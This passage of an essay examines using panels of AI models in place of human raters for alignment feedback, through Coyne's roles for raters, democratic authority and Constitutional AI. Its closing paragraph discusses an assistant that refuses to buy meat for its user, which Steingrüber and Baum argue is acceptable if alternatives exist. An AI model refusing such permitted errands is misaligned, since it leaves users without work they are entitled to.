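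One response is to use the theorem conditionally. If there is a correct answer, a competent and independent majority will probably find it. People can accept this without deciding whether a correct answer exists, and if none does, their vote can still be a fair way to settle the matter. A vote among models lacks this second justification. If there is no correct answer, the majority shows only which reply most of the models favour, and treating the models equally does not make the vote fair to the people it affects.

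The meaning of correlation also depends on whether the question has a correct answer. Nine judges that all approve a dangerous dose of a medicine have made the same factual error, but nine that all prefer a blunt reply to a tactful one may just have the same taste. When a question has no correct answer, there are no errors to correlate, and the concern is instead that one taste will influence every model trained on the feedback.

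Many questions fall between these cases because a community's attitudes provide the standard. Whether a phrase would offend people in a certain country is a factual question about those people, and the answer may be a percentage. If 60% would find it offensive, Coyne's view implies that a developer should record that percentage instead of only labeling the phrase offensive. Nine models that all label it offensive would match the majority view but would not show that 40% disagree.

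A single request can involve both facts and contested values. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a position on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but he thinks deciding whether the model should say so calls for democratic input. An accurate judge could identify the winner without having any special claim to make that decision.

### What the raters are for

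Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters and gives examples of questions suited to each. Raters can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

| Question | Role of the raters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with some evidence about customers | There is no objective answer, and designers have rights over their product |
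| Is the stated dose of a medicine correct? | Evidence about a fact | There is an objective answer |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about the community | The community's standards settle it |
| Should the model take a position on a disputed election? | Authority | The decision needs democratic legitimacy |

#### Extending the designers' judgment

OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, to their own preferences. They selected raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, using 75% agreement as a rough threshold. When raters stand in for the designers in this way, disagreement among raters is mostly noise, and the designers can overrule any rater who misunderstands them.

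Uniform model judges may do this job better than a varied group of people. They all apply the written policy in much the same way, and the designers can check their accuracy on a sample because the designers' own judgment is the standard. Correlation can still cause harm if every judge misreads the policy in the same way. But a consistent misreading is easier to notice and correct than hundreds of unrelated ones, provided the designers examine the kind of item on which it occurs.

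#### Providing evidence

Correlated errors matter most when raters provide evidence, because a vote that is likely to repeat earlier mistakes adds less information. Some developers have relied on variety among raters for this evidence. Coyne quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Replacing those raters with a model panel would remove much of the basis for that hope unless the panel were similarly varied.

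Accuracy on average may not be enough either. Coyne argues that outsiders often can't anticipate how a decision will harm others. He draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. For judgments about harm, he recommends a wide range of raters, because each may recognise harms that the rest would miss. A model may have been trained on accounts of many such harms, and could sometimes identify one that a small group of raters would overlook. But if all the models miss the same harm, their agreement could lead designers to believe it doesn't exist.

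#### Exercising authority

If raters have authority, designers have a reason to act on their judgments because of who the raters are, even when the designers disagree. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have this authority, but a group might if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agreed to be bound by its decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

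A panel of models meets the first condition only if models can represent people without being people. Thirty-two models are not a sample of the public, and adding more doesn't make them one. No one in the public has chosen them as representatives either, so it is unclear how a panel of models could have this kind of authority, however accurate it was.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, is a possible reply. It trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item, then lets the developer choose which people or groups make up the jury, and in what proportions. If the predictions are good, the verdict at least depends on particular people's views. But those people have not considered the item themselves, and the developer still chooses the jury. Any authority the method has seems to come from the people whose votes it predicts and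 from how the developer chose them.

Human juries combine two of Coyne's roles. He cites Estlund's view that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Only the first reason applies to a panel of models, and correlated errors weaken it.

Coyne also warns that a company may claim to rely on independent evidence or public authority while keeping control. The claim can make the company seem less responsible for harm than it is. For example, a company that cites the approval of nine models may have chosen the models, written their instructions and decided how to count their votes.

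### Who chooses the principles

Much of the democratic decision-making could happen before any rating begins. Steingrüber and Baum regard human feedback and Constitutional AI as techniques for making a system follow standards, not for choosing them. Either technique can serve standards chosen by experts or by the public. On this view, replacing human raters with models takes no power from the public if the public has already made the important choices.

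Coyne reads Constitutional AI as a mixture of roles. The designers extend their own judgment by writing fairly specific principles, while the model provides evidence, or perhaps some form of authority, when it interprets them. He thinks combining these roles is often incoherent in ordinary human feedback, because raters can't follow both the designers' preferences and an independent standard when the two conflict.

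In Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to be representative selects the principles. Coyne argues that the model then extends that group's judgments instead of the designers'. This is the most promising way to reconcile model raters with democratic authority, because the models no longer have to represent anyone. In a related method, Inverse Constitutional AI, a model derives principles from human ratings, but the raters have judged only particular replies and have not agreed to any general principle.

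How much the public has decided depends on how specific the principles are. A rule against recommending more than the maximum dose on a medicine's label leaves a judge little discretion, but an instruction to choose the less harmful reply requires the judge to decide what counts as harm and which harms matter most. A hundred people would interpret that instruction in many ways, while a panel of similar models might apply one interpretation to the whole dataset. To keep control, the public body would need to see some of the panel's verdicts, especially on difficult cases, and be able to revise the principles in response.

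The variety of models available to users matters too. Steingrüber and Baum consider an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user. They argue that this isn't coercion if the user can easily buy meat without it or switch to an assistant with different standards, so they suggest keeping differently aligned systems available. If rival companies train their models with judges that share the same leanings, users could find that all the assistants on offer refuse the same requests.
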